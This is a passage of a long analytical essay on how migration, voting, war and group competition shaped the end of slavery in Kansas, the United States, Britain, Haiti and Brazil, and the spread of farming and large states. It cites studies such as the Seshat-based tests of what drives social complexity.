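Kansas could not become a state without a constitution that Congress accepted, and each side wrote constitutions that the other refused to vote on.

| Vote | For | Against | Who mostly stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topeka constitution, December 1855 | 1,731 | 46 | Pro-slavery settlers |
| Lecompton constitution, December 1857 | 6,266 with slavery, 567 "without" | No such option | Free-state settlers |
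| Lecompton constitution, January 1858 | 162 | 10,226 | Pro-slavery settlers |
| Lecompton constitution, August 1858 | 1,788 | 11,300 | Neither side boycotted |
| Wyandotte constitution, October 1859 | 10,421 | 5,530 | Neither side boycotted |

The Lecompton convention, which free-state settlers had also boycotted, shows how much power an agenda setter has. Voters could choose its constitution "with slavery" or "without slavery", but could not reject the constitution itself. Even the version "without slavery" let owners keep the people they already held in Kansas. The constitution also ruled out amendments until after 1864 and permanently barred any that would affect the ownership of slaves. A minority that expected newcomers to outnumber it was trying to stop them from abolishing slavery, helped by what the historian Zach Garrison describes as voter intimidation and illegal voting by Missourians.

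Free-state settlers had by then won control of the territorial legislature, and in January 1858 they held a second vote in which people could reject the constitution. Freehling (2007), in *The Road to Disunion*, combines the two boycotted votes to get 6,428 in favour and 10,793 against. He counts the 567 "without slavery" ballots as opposition, although they also accepted the constitution. Counting them in favour would still leave a large majority against.

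President James Buchanan nevertheless asked Congress to admit Kansas under the Lecompton constitution. Congress eventually sent the constitution back to the settlers, who rejected it by 11,300 votes to 1,788, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Lecompton Constitution*.

The settlers approved the antislavery Wyandotte constitution the following year with 65% of the vote, though *Slavery All the Time, Or Not At All* (Cheatham 1998) shows that the election was badly run. The two parties told local officials to send the returns to different places, and the official count had no votes from 12 of the 39 counties. Newspapers printed results for four of the missing counties, and adding them brings the totals to 10,543 for and 5,746 against, a margin large enough that the errors did not change the result.

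The people with most at stake could not vote in any of these contests, which excluded women, Black people and most Native Americans. Cheatham describes squatters who voted for the Wyandotte constitution at Drywood, on Cherokee Nation land. The Cherokee, some of whom owned slaves, asked the federal government to remove the squatters, but it failed to do so.

Winning the vote did not free anyone immediately. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in a territory. When the Kansas legislature banned it in 1860, a territorial judge held the ban unconstitutional and ruled for a man who claimed a runaway named Fanny as his slave. The settlers could abolish slavery only by becoming a state, and Southern senators were blocking admission. The Senate passed the admission bill on 21 January 1861, the day senators from three seceding states withdrew,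 and Kansas joined the Union eight days later.

Migration largely decided whether Kansas would allow slavery. The population grew from about 8,600 in early 1855 to about 107,000 in 1860, and most of the newcomers wanted a free state. The replicator equation describes a local majority's growth through migration as well as through births. The free states had about twice as many free people as the slave states in 1850, so they had more potential settlers. Slaveholders who moved to a territory also risked losing their expensive investment in enslaved people if it voted to ban slavery, a risk that farmers from free states such as Ohio did not face.

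### The Civil War and the missing votes

The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, but the free population grew faster, from 3.2 million to 27.5 million. Immigrants mostly settled in the North, and the free states' majority in the House of Representatives grew with each census.

In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with just under 40% of the popular vote and almost no support in the South. He had promised to keep slavery out of the territories and to leave it alone in the states that already had it. As in Kansas, people who expected to lose every future vote did not accept the result. Seven slave states seceded before he took office, and four more followed.

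Abolition by constitutional amendment was almost impossible while the slave states stayed in the Union. An amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, and fifteen of them allowed slavery. If all fifteen refused, 45 free states would have had to ratify, which would have required a Union of at least 60 states, ten more than the United States has today.

Lincoln offered to pay the slave states that had not seceded to abolish slavery. In March 1862 he calculated that freeing everyone enslaved in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and Washington, D.C., at $400 per person, would cost about $173 million, less than 87 days of war. Congress paid owners in Washington to free about 3,000 people, but the four states refused the offer.

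Early in the Civil War, in July 1861, Congress resolved that the North was fighting to preserve the Union and had no intention of interfering with slavery in the states. Enslaved people made that position hard to maintain by escaping to Union camps, since sending them back would have returned labourers to the enemy. Perhaps half a million had escaped by the end of the war. The Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 declared enslaved people in rebel territory free as a military measure, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Many Northerners who cared little about slavery as a moral question came to support abolition because it would help them win the war.

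The North's victory was less certain than its larger population would suggest. It had about 22 million people to the Confederacy's 9 million, of whom 3.5 million were enslaved, so a contest function would make the North a strong favourite. But in August 1864 Lincoln expected to lose the election to George McClellan, whose party's platform called for an end to the fighting and a negotiated peace. Union troops took Atlanta in September, and Lincoln won in November. If Atlanta had held out until after the election, slavery might have lasted much longer in at least part of the country.

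The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery throughout the United States, passed the Senate in April 1864 by 38 votes to 6 and the House in January 1865 by 119 to 56. Both votes exceeded the required two thirds because the Confederate states had no members present. The table shows what would have happened if their members had all attended and voted no.

| Chamber | Actual vote | Share in favour | Vote with all Confederate seats opposed | Share in favour |
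|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 38–6 | 86% | 38–28 | 58% |
| House | 119–56 | 68% | 119–114 | 51% |

Ratification depended on the war even more directly. The government counted the defeated states as part of the Union, so 27 of the 36 states had to approve. Georgia became the twenty-seventh in early December 1865, and eight of the 27 were former Confederate states. Four of those eight had governments organised under Union occupation, including one in Virginia that controlled only a small part of the state. President Andrew Johnson had made clear to the other four that he expected them to ratify before they returned to Congress.

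That same month, Congress refused to seat the members these states had elected, although the Secretary of State counted their ratifications. Some Republicans had argued that only loyal states should count. There were 25 loyal states, and the 19 that had ratified were just enough to make three quarters. The amendment would therefore have passed under either rule, but both rules depended on the North having won the war.

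The war established a lasting ban on owning people, but it did not establish the belief that Black Americans were equal citizens. Legal slavery has never returned, and no serious movement has tried to bring it back. The difficulty of repealing an amendment can't by itself explain this, because the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, which banned racial discrimination in voting, was just as hard to repeal and fared much worse. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, state governments there used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence, and by about 1900 they had largely succeeded in keeping Black men from voting. Southern states also exploited the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for convicted criminals by leasing prisoners, most of them Black, to mines and plantations.

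### Petitions, compensation and patrols in Britain

Fewer than one British adult in ten could vote when the campaign began, so abolitionists relied on petitions. In 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure, and war with revolutionary France soon made reform in general look dangerous.

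Abolitionists eventually got around this by changing what Parliament voted on. In 1806 they backed a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy and foreign colonies, and presented it as a way to hurt France. The bill eliminated a large part of the trade with little fuss. The Act of 1807 then banned the rest, after a vote of 283 to 16 in the Commons.

Slavery itself continued in the colonies for another generation. At the end of 1831 up to 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica joined a revolt, and the colonists' brutality in putting it down shocked many people in Britain. A reform of Parliament in 1832 removed many of the seats that planters and their allies had held. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions with about 1.3 million signatures and passed an Act to free about 800,000 people.

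The owners received £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, or £25 for each person they had held. The people they had enslaved received nothing and had to work without pay for most of the week as "apprentices" until 1838. Compensation persuaded planters who might otherwise have resisted to accept abolition, so Britain avoided a civil war over the issue. The groups represented in Parliament reached this compromise partly by requiring unpaid labour from the enslaved, who had no representation there.

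Britain also spent a great deal on stopping other countries' slave traders. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that the campaign cost about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that roughly 5,000 Britons died in it. For comparison, the United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and most give less. Naval patrols were only a small part of the cost, and most of it came from lost trade and more expensive sugar, as British colonies fell behind Cuba and Brazil, where planters kept importing slaves. The estimate of these losses depends on a guess about how British sugar would have done without abolition, so the total could be quite wrong.

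Kaufmann and Pape do not think the average British voter was willing to pay this much. They argue that governments needed the support of a religious minority who cared intensely about slavery, because the parties were evenly matched. If they are right, bargaining around votes gave this minority more influence than its numbers alone would have, because its members felt so strongly.

### Abolition by arms in Haiti

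Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, had about 500,000 enslaved people in 1789, close to 90% of its population. A vote of all adults would have ended slavery, but only white men could vote. In August 1791 enslaved people in the north rebelled, burned hundreds of plantations and fought the colonists to a stalemate.

Britain and Spain then went to war with France and invaded the colony. In 1793 the French commissioners there, desperate for soldiers, offered freedom to those who would fight for the Republic and then to everyone else. In February 1794 the National Convention in Paris voted to extend abolition to all French colonies, largely recognising what the rebels had already won.

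Napoleon sent armies to retake the French Caribbean in 1802. Abolition in both Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue rested on the decree of 1794. In Guadeloupe, French troops defeated the Black soldiers who resisted them and restored slavery, which lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, news from Guadeloupe helped turn people against the French, and Haitian resistance and yellow fever together destroyed Napoleon's army. The colony declared independence as Haiti on 1 January 1804 and has never restored slavery. Because the two colonies had the same decree but different military outcomes, the contrast suggests that the decree alone did not protect people from re-enslavement.

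Haitians won their war, but their first rulers forced people to keep working on plantations because they needed exports to pay for an army. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former owners, and Haiti spent generations paying off the resulting debts. In Cuba, planters bought more slaves to fill the gap that Haiti had left in the sugar market.

### Free labour as a competitor

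If free labour had been more productive, slavery might have disappeared without petitions or armies, because planters who hired workers would have driven the others out of business. Eric Williams made the best-known economic argument about British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the British sugar colonies had been in decline since the American Revolution, and that manufacturers turned against slavery once it no longer served their interests. He was also attacking a self-congratulatory tradition in which British historians gave all the credit to a few virtuous men in Parliament.

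Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) seriously weakened the first part of this argument. He used trade figures to show that the sugar colonies were at least as important to British commerce around 1807 as they had been before American independence. They declined after abolition, and partly because of it. Economic interests may still have affected the timing of abolition, since the revolt in Saint-Domingue had removed Britain's main competitor and some planters in the older colonies were happy to deny new slaves to their rivals.

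American evidence also counts against the idea that slavery was dying out. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that Southern slave farms got about 35% more output from the same land, labour and capital than Northern free farms did. Critics such as the economic historian Gavin Wright replied that this figure partly reflected cotton's record harvest and strong demand in 1860, the year the data came from. But the critics mostly agreed that slavery was profitable. Slave prices were near their peak in 1860, which is hard to explain if buyers expected slavery to fail soon.

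Part of the planters' advantage came from forcing enslaved people to work in gangs at a pace that free workers would not accept. After the war, most freed families refused gang work and rented small plots instead. Slavery was therefore efficient for owners in the sense that they profited by taking from the people they enslaved.

Free societies outgrew slave societies by attracting more immigrants, which gave them more voters in Kansas and more soldiers in the Civil War. This faster growth mattered a great deal to the end of American slavery, but only because people used their greater numbers to vote and fight.

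### Whether abolition was contingent

MacAskill takes the weakness of the economic explanation as a reason to think abolition might not have happened. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that most large agricultural societies had practised slavery for thousands of years, that it was still profitable when Britain turned against it, and that the organised campaign grew out of a small group of Quakers. Many other countries then abolished slavery under British influence or pressure, so their abolitions are not independent evidence that slavery was bound to end. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of the book, Wolfendale presents abolitionism as MacAskill's main example of how a small group can bring about a large change.

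MacAskill draws on Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown points out that many people in Britain disliked slavery for decades before anyone organised against it, so disapproval alone does not explain the campaign. He thinks the American Revolution prompted it. During the war, Americans and Britons accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty. Losing the colonies gave the British a reason to prove their virtue, and opposing the slave trade became a way to earn moral prestige. If Britain had kept its American colonies, planters from Virginia to Barbados would have formed a much stronger lobby within the empire.

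MacAskill told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Will MacAskill*, that abolition and democracy were among the gains that "we could have lost". He considers economic growth much less contingent, because if one society grows while a thousand others stand still, it eventually makes up nearly the whole economy. Abolition had no comparable advantage. But he also said that moral progress is not a random walk, because he thinks good arguments have some influence, though a weak one, on what people believe.

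Many historians would object that this story gives too large a role to a few British campaigners. C. L. R. James's *The Black Jacobins* (1938) and Manisha Sinha's *The Slave's Cause* (2016) put the resistance of enslaved people at the centre of abolition. People resisted slavery wherever it existed, without Quakers having to persuade them that it was wrong, so pressure against slavery looks much less accidental. Their resistance is weaker evidence that this pressure would have succeeded, because Haiti's was the only slave revolt in the Americas that permanently ended slavery in a whole country.

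In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), Thomas Haskell offered a different reason to expect a movement like the British one. He argued that trade taught people to keep promises and to think about the distant effects of their actions, which made them feel responsible for strangers' suffering. On this theory, some commercial society would have turned against slavery sooner or later. The Netherlands fits the theory poorly. It was one of the most commercial societies in the world, but its abolitionist movement was weak, and it did not free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

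The two sides may disagree less about the past than they seem to, because a small chance of success in each decade adds up. Suppose that without the British campaign, another movement had a 5% chance per decade of starting a worldwide turn against slavery. The chance that one would have done so by 2017, 21 decades after the Act of 1807, is about 66%. At 2% per decade it is 35%, and at 10% it is 89%. Nobody knows the right figure. Historians who emphasise resistance or commerce have good reasons to choose a higher one, but even at 10% per decade there is an 11% chance that slavery would still have been widespread in 2017. The delay would also probably have meant that tens of millions more people lived and died enslaved.

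### Brazil in 1888

Brazil imported more enslaved Africans than any other country and had promised Britain in the 1820s to stop. It passed a ban in 1831 but barely enforced it. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Within months the Brazilian parliament passed a second ban, which the government enforced.

Brazil's ban on importing captives had a much larger effect than the American ban of 1808. In the United States births exceeded deaths, so the number of enslaved people more than tripled after imports became illegal. In Brazil deaths and grants of freedom outnumbered births, so the enslaved population shrank without new captives. A Brazilian law of 1871 declared that children born to enslaved mothers would be free, although owners could keep them working until they were 21. Brazil's enslaved population fell from about 1.5 million in 1872 to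 about 720,000 in 1887.

By then thousands of people were walking off the coffee plantations of São Paulo, and army officers asked the government not to make their soldiers hunt runaways. Many planters began hiring Italian immigrants or freed their workers, hoping they would stay. In May 1888 parliament abolished slavery without compensating the owners. Only about 1% of Brazilians could vote at the time, and only nine members of the lower house opposed the bill.

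## The spread of farming and of large states

Twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. By 1500 CE, only about 1% of the world's people still did, according to an estimate in Richard Lee and Irven DeVore's *Man the Hunter* (1968). Farming spread without a parliament voting for it or a conqueror decreeing it. Assadi uses this change as his main historical example of competition taking the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

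Farming gets more food from the same land than foraging, so farming communities grew larger. As they grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land and tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi adds that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably have kept foraging if the whole world could have decided together. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody chose it.

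### Poor health and fast growth

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that farming villages developed independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age, and that the population then grew rapidly in many of them. Most foragers known to anthropologists lived at well under one person per square kilometre, and even simple farming can often feed ten times as many. But the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) estimated that the first cereal farmers got fewer calories per hour of labour than foragers did.

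Their skeletons suggest that farming also harmed their health. Clark Spencer Larsen (1995) reviewed studies from many parts of the world and found that nutrition generally got worse with farming, while disease and birth rates rose. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, maize farmers were about four times as likely as earlier foragers to have pitted skull bones, often a sign of anaemia, and about three times as likely to have bone damage from infections. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were almost 4 cm shorter than the foragers before them.

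Skeletal evidence can be misleading, however. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a disease has to last for some time before it marks the skeleton, so a damaged bone may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others quickly. Cemeteries of growing populations also contain more children, which makes lives look shorter than they were. The height comparison avoids some of these problems and supports the same conclusion.

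A less healthy population can still outgrow a healthier one if its women have enough children. Suppose a forager woman has four children and half of them reach adulthood, which keeps the population constant. A farmer woman has six, and only 40% survive. A farmer's child is more likely to die young, but 2.4 survive per woman, so the population grows by 20% per generation. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, it is 38 times its original size.

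Something similar has happened among the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and started to farm. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) found that the more settled mothers had more illness in their families and lost more children, but had so many more births that they still raised larger families.

### Replacement and adoption

Farming could have spread because farmers moved or because foragers copied them. Robert Sokal and colleagues (1991), whose work Assadi cites, compared inherited blood proteins in living Europeans with the dates when farming reached different places. The further apart the dates for two places were, the more their people tended to differ genetically, even after allowing for the distance between the places. The team concluded that farmers had moved across Europe and mixed with the people they met.

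The DNA of living Europeans is poor evidence of events 8,000 years ago because other people have arrived since. DNA from ancient skeletons is much better evidence, and it shows large differences between regions.

| Region | Ancestry of early farmers | Main way farming arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Central Anatolia | About 90% from local foragers | Local people took it up |
| Germany | Usually over 90% from Anatolian farmers | Migration |
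| Britain | About 75% from Anatolian farmers, 25% from European foragers | Migration |
| Lower Rhine and Meuse | About half from foragers, as late as 2500 BCE | Local people took up parts of it |

The Anatolian figure comes from Michal Feldman and colleagues (2019), the German one from Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017), and the British one from Selina Brace and colleagues (2019). Most of the forager ancestry in Britain came from people the farmers had met on the continent, so Britain's own foragers contributed very little. The wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse, which Iñigo Olalde and colleagues (2025) studied, were good for fishing and hunting but bad for growing cereals. In Morocco, Luciana Simões and colleagues (2023) found that migrants from Iberia brought farming about 7,400 years ago and that local foragers soon adopted it.

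*Beyond broad strokes* (2019), a review of research on ancient genomes, treats farming in Europe as the classic test of whether genes and technologies spread together. Bell Beaker pottery, which spread across western and central Europe between about 2750 and 2500 BCE, shows that the same technology can spread with or without large migrations. It spread in Iberia at first with little migration, but it arrived in Britain with newcomers who replaced about 90% of the existing population's ancestry within a few centuries. That population was descended from the farmers who had earlier replaced the foragers.

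The DNA is good evidence of replacement but does not show how much of it was violent. If farmers filled a region at 20 times the foragers' density before the two groups mixed, the combined population would have only about 5% forager ancestry even if every forager married peacefully into it. Foragers may also have died of diseases that farmers carried, or left when game became scarce.

Archaeologists have found plenty of evidence of violence among farmers. At Talheim in Germany, attackers killed 34 people around 5000 BCE and threw them into a pit. The victims were farmers, and the killers probably were too. Early farming populations in Europe repeatedly boomed and collapsed, and Complexity Science Hub's *Was warfare responsible for the fall of small-scale societies?* describes research that attributes much of this pattern to violent conflict. Archaeologists have found far fewer mass graves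 of foragers killed by farmers. The claim that farmers usually won land by fighting is therefore the weakest step in Assadi's argument, at least for Europe, although they could also have won it by outnumbering everyone else.

### Whether communities chose to farm

David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people had much more choice than this account suggests. In the Middle East, about 3,000 years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and the appearance of fully domesticated crops, although deliberate breeding could have produced them in a few centuries. They conclude that many communities farmed a little when it suited them and avoided depending on it.

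Some communities also gave up crops after growing them for centuries. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller (2012) found that people in much of Britain largely abandoned cereals after about 3300 BCE and relied on herds and wild foods such as hazelnuts until the Bronze Age. *Cultural and Demic Diffusion of First Farmers, Herders, and their Innovations* (2015) simulates the spread of farming by both migration and imitation, but even this model probably leaves out a great deal. The paper warns that real decisions about whether to move or to learn from neighbours were at least as complex as the simulated ones.

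If people chose to farm, then farming wasn't forced on everybody, but people can choose each step without choosing the result. Suppose a valley feeds 100 foragers. A few families plant some barley as insurance against a bad year, and they raise more children. Ten generations later the valley has 1,000 people. They might all prefer the life their ancestors led, but 900 of them would have to leave or starve for the rest to get it back. The 100 people in a neighbouring valley, who never planted anything, now border 1,000 people who need land.

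Farming also changed what people had reason to value. Many mobile foragers expect a successful hunter to share meat with the whole camp. Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi (2013) argued that farming could spread only together with private property, because few people would plant a field if anyone could take the harvest. Farming did not always increase inequality immediately. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009) measured wealth inequality in 21 small societies on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same, to 1, where one person owns everything. Foragers averaged 0.25 and people with small garden plots 0.27, but farmers who used ploughs or other intensive methods averaged 0.48.

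### Selection between groups

If whole communities compete, a practice can spread because it helps the community even though it costs the individuals who follow it. Theorists call this group selection, or cultural group selection when people learn the practice instead of inheriting it genetically. It needs three conditions:

- Groups differ in the practice.
- The differences affect how well groups survive, grow or take over others.
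- Groups pass the practice on, so that new members and offshoot communities keep it.

For example, two villages have 100 people each. In the first, 80 people help to defend the village, and in the second, 20 do. The growth factor for non-helpers is 1 plus half the share of helpers in their village. For helpers it is 0.1 lower, because defence takes time and is dangerous. Children copy their parents.

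| | First village: helpers | First village: others | Second village: helpers | Second village: others | Helpers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 50.0% |
| Next generation | 104 | 28 | 20 | 88 | 51.7% |

The share of helpers falls inside each village, from 80% to 79% in one and from 20% to 19% in the other, but it rises overall because the village with more helpers grows faster. Suppose instead that people first move between the villages until one has 60% helpers and the other 40%. By the same calculation, the overall share then falls to 48.3%. Migration weakens group selection by reducing the differences between groups.

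Imitation can do the same if people copy whichever neighbour is doing best, since people who avoid defence do slightly better than their neighbours. But people also tend to copy the majority and punish those who break its rules, so newcomers often adopt local customs. Adrian Bell and colleagues (2009) estimated that neighbouring societies differ more than ten times as much in their values and beliefs as in their genes. This difference is a large part of why many researchers who reject group selection for genes take it seriously for culture.

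It is harder to judge how well groups pass on their practices. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, point out that cultural group selection depends on the same mechanisms that produce family trees of cultures, in which daughter societies inherit many of their parent society's customs together. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) reply that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful neighbour's traits, as when converts mix a new religion with their old one. Group selection may not explain which traits they adopt.

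### Group extinction in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, asked how fast cultural group selection could work in practice. They used reports by anthropologists who had worked in New Guinea when people still remembered life before colonial governments stopped the wars there. A group usually went extinct by breaking up after a defeat, and the survivors went to live with relatives and friends elsewhere. It was rare for everybody in the group to die.

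| People | Groups | Groups lost | Years covered | Loss per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mae Enga | 14 | 5 | 50 | 18% |
| Mendi | 9 | 3 | 50 | 17% |
| Tor | 26 | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Maring | 13 | 1 | 25 | 8% |
| Fore and Usurufa | 8–24 | 1 | 10 | 10–31% |

The highest rate depends on a single extinction in ten years and on how one counts the groups. Soltis and colleagues estimated that at rates like these, a practice that helped groups survive would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region.

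A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 18% of the groups without the practice break up each generation, groups with it never do, and surviving groups fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the practice to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.82 per generation. For the practice to spread from 10% to 90% of groups, that ratio must rise 81-fold, which takes about 22 generations, or 550 years. If 10% break up each generation instead, it takes about 1,040 years. These times are underestimates, because no single practice decides every war.

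Group extinction is therefore much too slow to explain something like the change in British opinion on slavery, which took about fifty years. It could still explain changes over thousands of years. Farming took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain.

Such extinctions may have left genetic traces elsewhere. Between about 7,000 and 5,000 years ago, the variety of Y chromosomes, which men inherit from their fathers, fell sharply in much of Europe, Asia and Africa, with no similar fall in DNA inherited from mothers. *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups* proposes that groups of related men were wiping one another out. Men in such a group share a Y chromosome, so when the group disappears, its lineage does too. But Léa Guyon and colleagues (2024) showed that the same pattern can arise peacefully if successful male lineages have more children and split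 into new clans.

### Simulating the growth of empires

Large states pose a puzzle similar to that of the village defenders. A state of millions needs officials who serve the central government rather than their relatives, and people who trust strangers from other ethnic groups. Norms that produce such behaviour help the whole state but disadvantage the groups that follow them, so they tend to decay. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) called such norms and institutions "ultrasocial" and proposed that war preserved them by eliminating the states that lost them.

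They tested the idea with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Its rules are fairly simple:

- The map consists of squares 100 km on a side. Every farming square starts as an independent state.
- Each square has a list of ultrasocial traits, each present or absent. Squares occasionally gain a trait and lose traits much more often.
- States attack neighbouring squares at random. A state's chance of winning rises with its size and its average number of ultrasocial traits. Mountains help the defender.
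- The winner annexes the losing square, which may then copy the winner's traits. Copying is more likely if the winner has better military technology and less likely in the mountains.
- Military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, starts next to the Eurasian steppe, where nomads rode horses, and gradually spreads outward.
- States sometimes break up. Large states are more likely to do so, and states with many ultrasocial traits are less likely to.

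"Copying" covers religious conversion, the replacement of a ruling class, expulsion and genocide, because each leaves the square with the winner's norms. The result therefore counts as the same whether the conquered people come to admire their new rulers or no longer exist.

Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation with historical maps for three 1,000-year periods. The maps showed how often each square had belonged to a state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The simulation explained 65% of the variation, but only 16% without the effect of military technology. Large states first appeared in Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China, and later in places farther from the steppe, such as Japan, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

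That is an impressive fit for so few rules, though less impressive than the map's 7,941 squares suggest. One empire can cover hundreds of squares, so neighbouring squares are far from independent tests. A separate statistical analysis that allowed for this explained 42% of the variation using distance from the steppe (the strongest predictor), how long people had farmed, and elevation.

Russell Thomas, a computational social scientist, objected in *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?* (2013) that the simulation fits many other explanations equally well. He pointed out that "warfare" in the program could be any process by which territory changes hands, including colonisation and peaceful annexation, and that "ultrasocial traits" could be anything that makes a state powerful. The researchers had found that scattering military technology at random ruined the fit. Thomas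 thought a fairer test, which they had not run, would start the technology in the places that already had complex societies in 1500 BCE. He suspected that this would produce the same map without any role for the steppe.

The researchers replied that ultrasocial traits differ from ordinary assets because they disadvantage the smaller groups inside a state, and that the model's accuracy "speaks for itself". Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, answered that many models can fit the same data, so a good fit means little until somebody tests the model against a serious rival. He seems right. The simulation shows only that war could have produced the pattern of empires.

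In *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the simulation and got a similar fit. They then changed one rule so that states preferred to attack weaker neighbours.

| Period | Original | Rebuilt version | States prefer weak targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
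| 500–1500 CE | 48% | 49% | 26% |

Under the new rule, large states spread almost everywhere, and it hardly mattered where military technology began. This is a serious problem, since real rulers presumably did prefer weak targets. The simulation also reproduces individual states poorly. In the area of the Roman Empire, it usually produced many tiny states and a few short-lived large ones. Madge and colleagues attribute this to each state having at least a 5% chance of breaking up in every two-year step, and so less than an 8% chance of lasting a century. The simulated empires did match the locations of historical cities quite well, although nobody had designed the rules to do that.

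### Rival explanations and missing data

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested war against the main alternative explanations for social complexity in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a databank on past societies compiled by researchers and historical experts. Their sample covered 373 societies from 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government. They looked for conditions in one century that predicted these measures in the next, allowing for how complex the society already was.

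The researchers tested 17 possible predictors, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They tried all 131,072 combinations, with a penalty for including more predictors. The spread of iron weapons and cavalry was the best predictor. The general level of military technology, the productivity of farming and the time since people had adopted it also helped to predict all three measures. None of the other explanations received consistent support.

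Weapons and large states may be correlated because large states can afford better weapons, rather than because better weapons help create large states. Using earlier centuries to predict later ones partly addresses this problem. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) also found that military technology tended to follow world population, contact between regions, and the spread of iron and horse riding more than the size or government of individual states. But the study used weapons and armour as a stand-in for the intensity of war, and some peaceful societies may have bought armour while some violent ones could not afford it.

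The Americas are harder to explain, since people there had neither horses nor iron weapons before Europeans arrived. Big Think's account of the research noted that the conflict variables fail to explain the rise of the Inca Empire. War may still have mattered to the Inca, who conquered many of their neighbours without cavalry.

The databank also has gaps, which undermined an earlier study. In 2019 several of the same researchers reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that about 60% of the entries on such gods were missing, and that the analysis had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. The conclusion depended on that choice, and the researchers retracted the article in 2021. For the 2022 test they filled gaps with many alternative sets of plausible values, which is a better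 method but still involves guessing.

Independent confirmation is scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. Errors in how Seshat's experts classified past societies could therefore affect most of these studies.

### Territory and welfare

The rise of farming was highly persistent and probably not very path-dependent, since people in about a dozen regions started farming independently. Large states also arose independently in several parts of the world, but they were less persistent. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often shrunk or lost complexity, although increases were more common. Chance had much more influence on which people's customs spread with the new states. For example, wild horses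 survived on the Eurasian steppe but died out in the Americas thousands of years before anyone there could have tamed them.

Selection between groups favoured practices that helped a community take and keep land. Some of these practices also benefited the people who followed them. Joerg Baten and colleagues (2023) examined over 3,500 skeletons from the ancient Middle East and found that deadly head injuries and weapon wounds became less common as early states consolidated in the Bronze Age. Trust between strangers and schools for officials probably helped ordinary people too. But states also spread forced labour, conscription and heavy taxes on grain. Nikola Koepke and Baten (2005) found that Europeans grew taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, when the western Roman Empire was collapsing.

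A practice that improves people's lives but makes them easier to conquer can last a long time if nobody dangerous lives nearby. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, were descended from Polynesian farmers but became foragers because their crops would not grow there. After a period of feuds, they adopted a law against killing and kept it for centuries.

In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from New Zealand with guns and began to claim the islands. The Moriori outnumbered them and held a council to decide whether to fight. They chose to keep their law, which their descendants still honour, and to offer to share the land. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 killing, slavery and disease had reduced the Moriori from about 1,700 people to 101.

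## Religious minorities with high birth rates

A group's values can lose ground without an armed conquest like the one the Moriori suffered, if its members have fewer children than their neighbours or lose more of those children to other ways of life. The Amish and Israel's Haredim, two religious minorities in rich democracies, are growing through births by 2.5% to 3.5% a year, fast enough to double every 20 to 28 years.

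### The Amish

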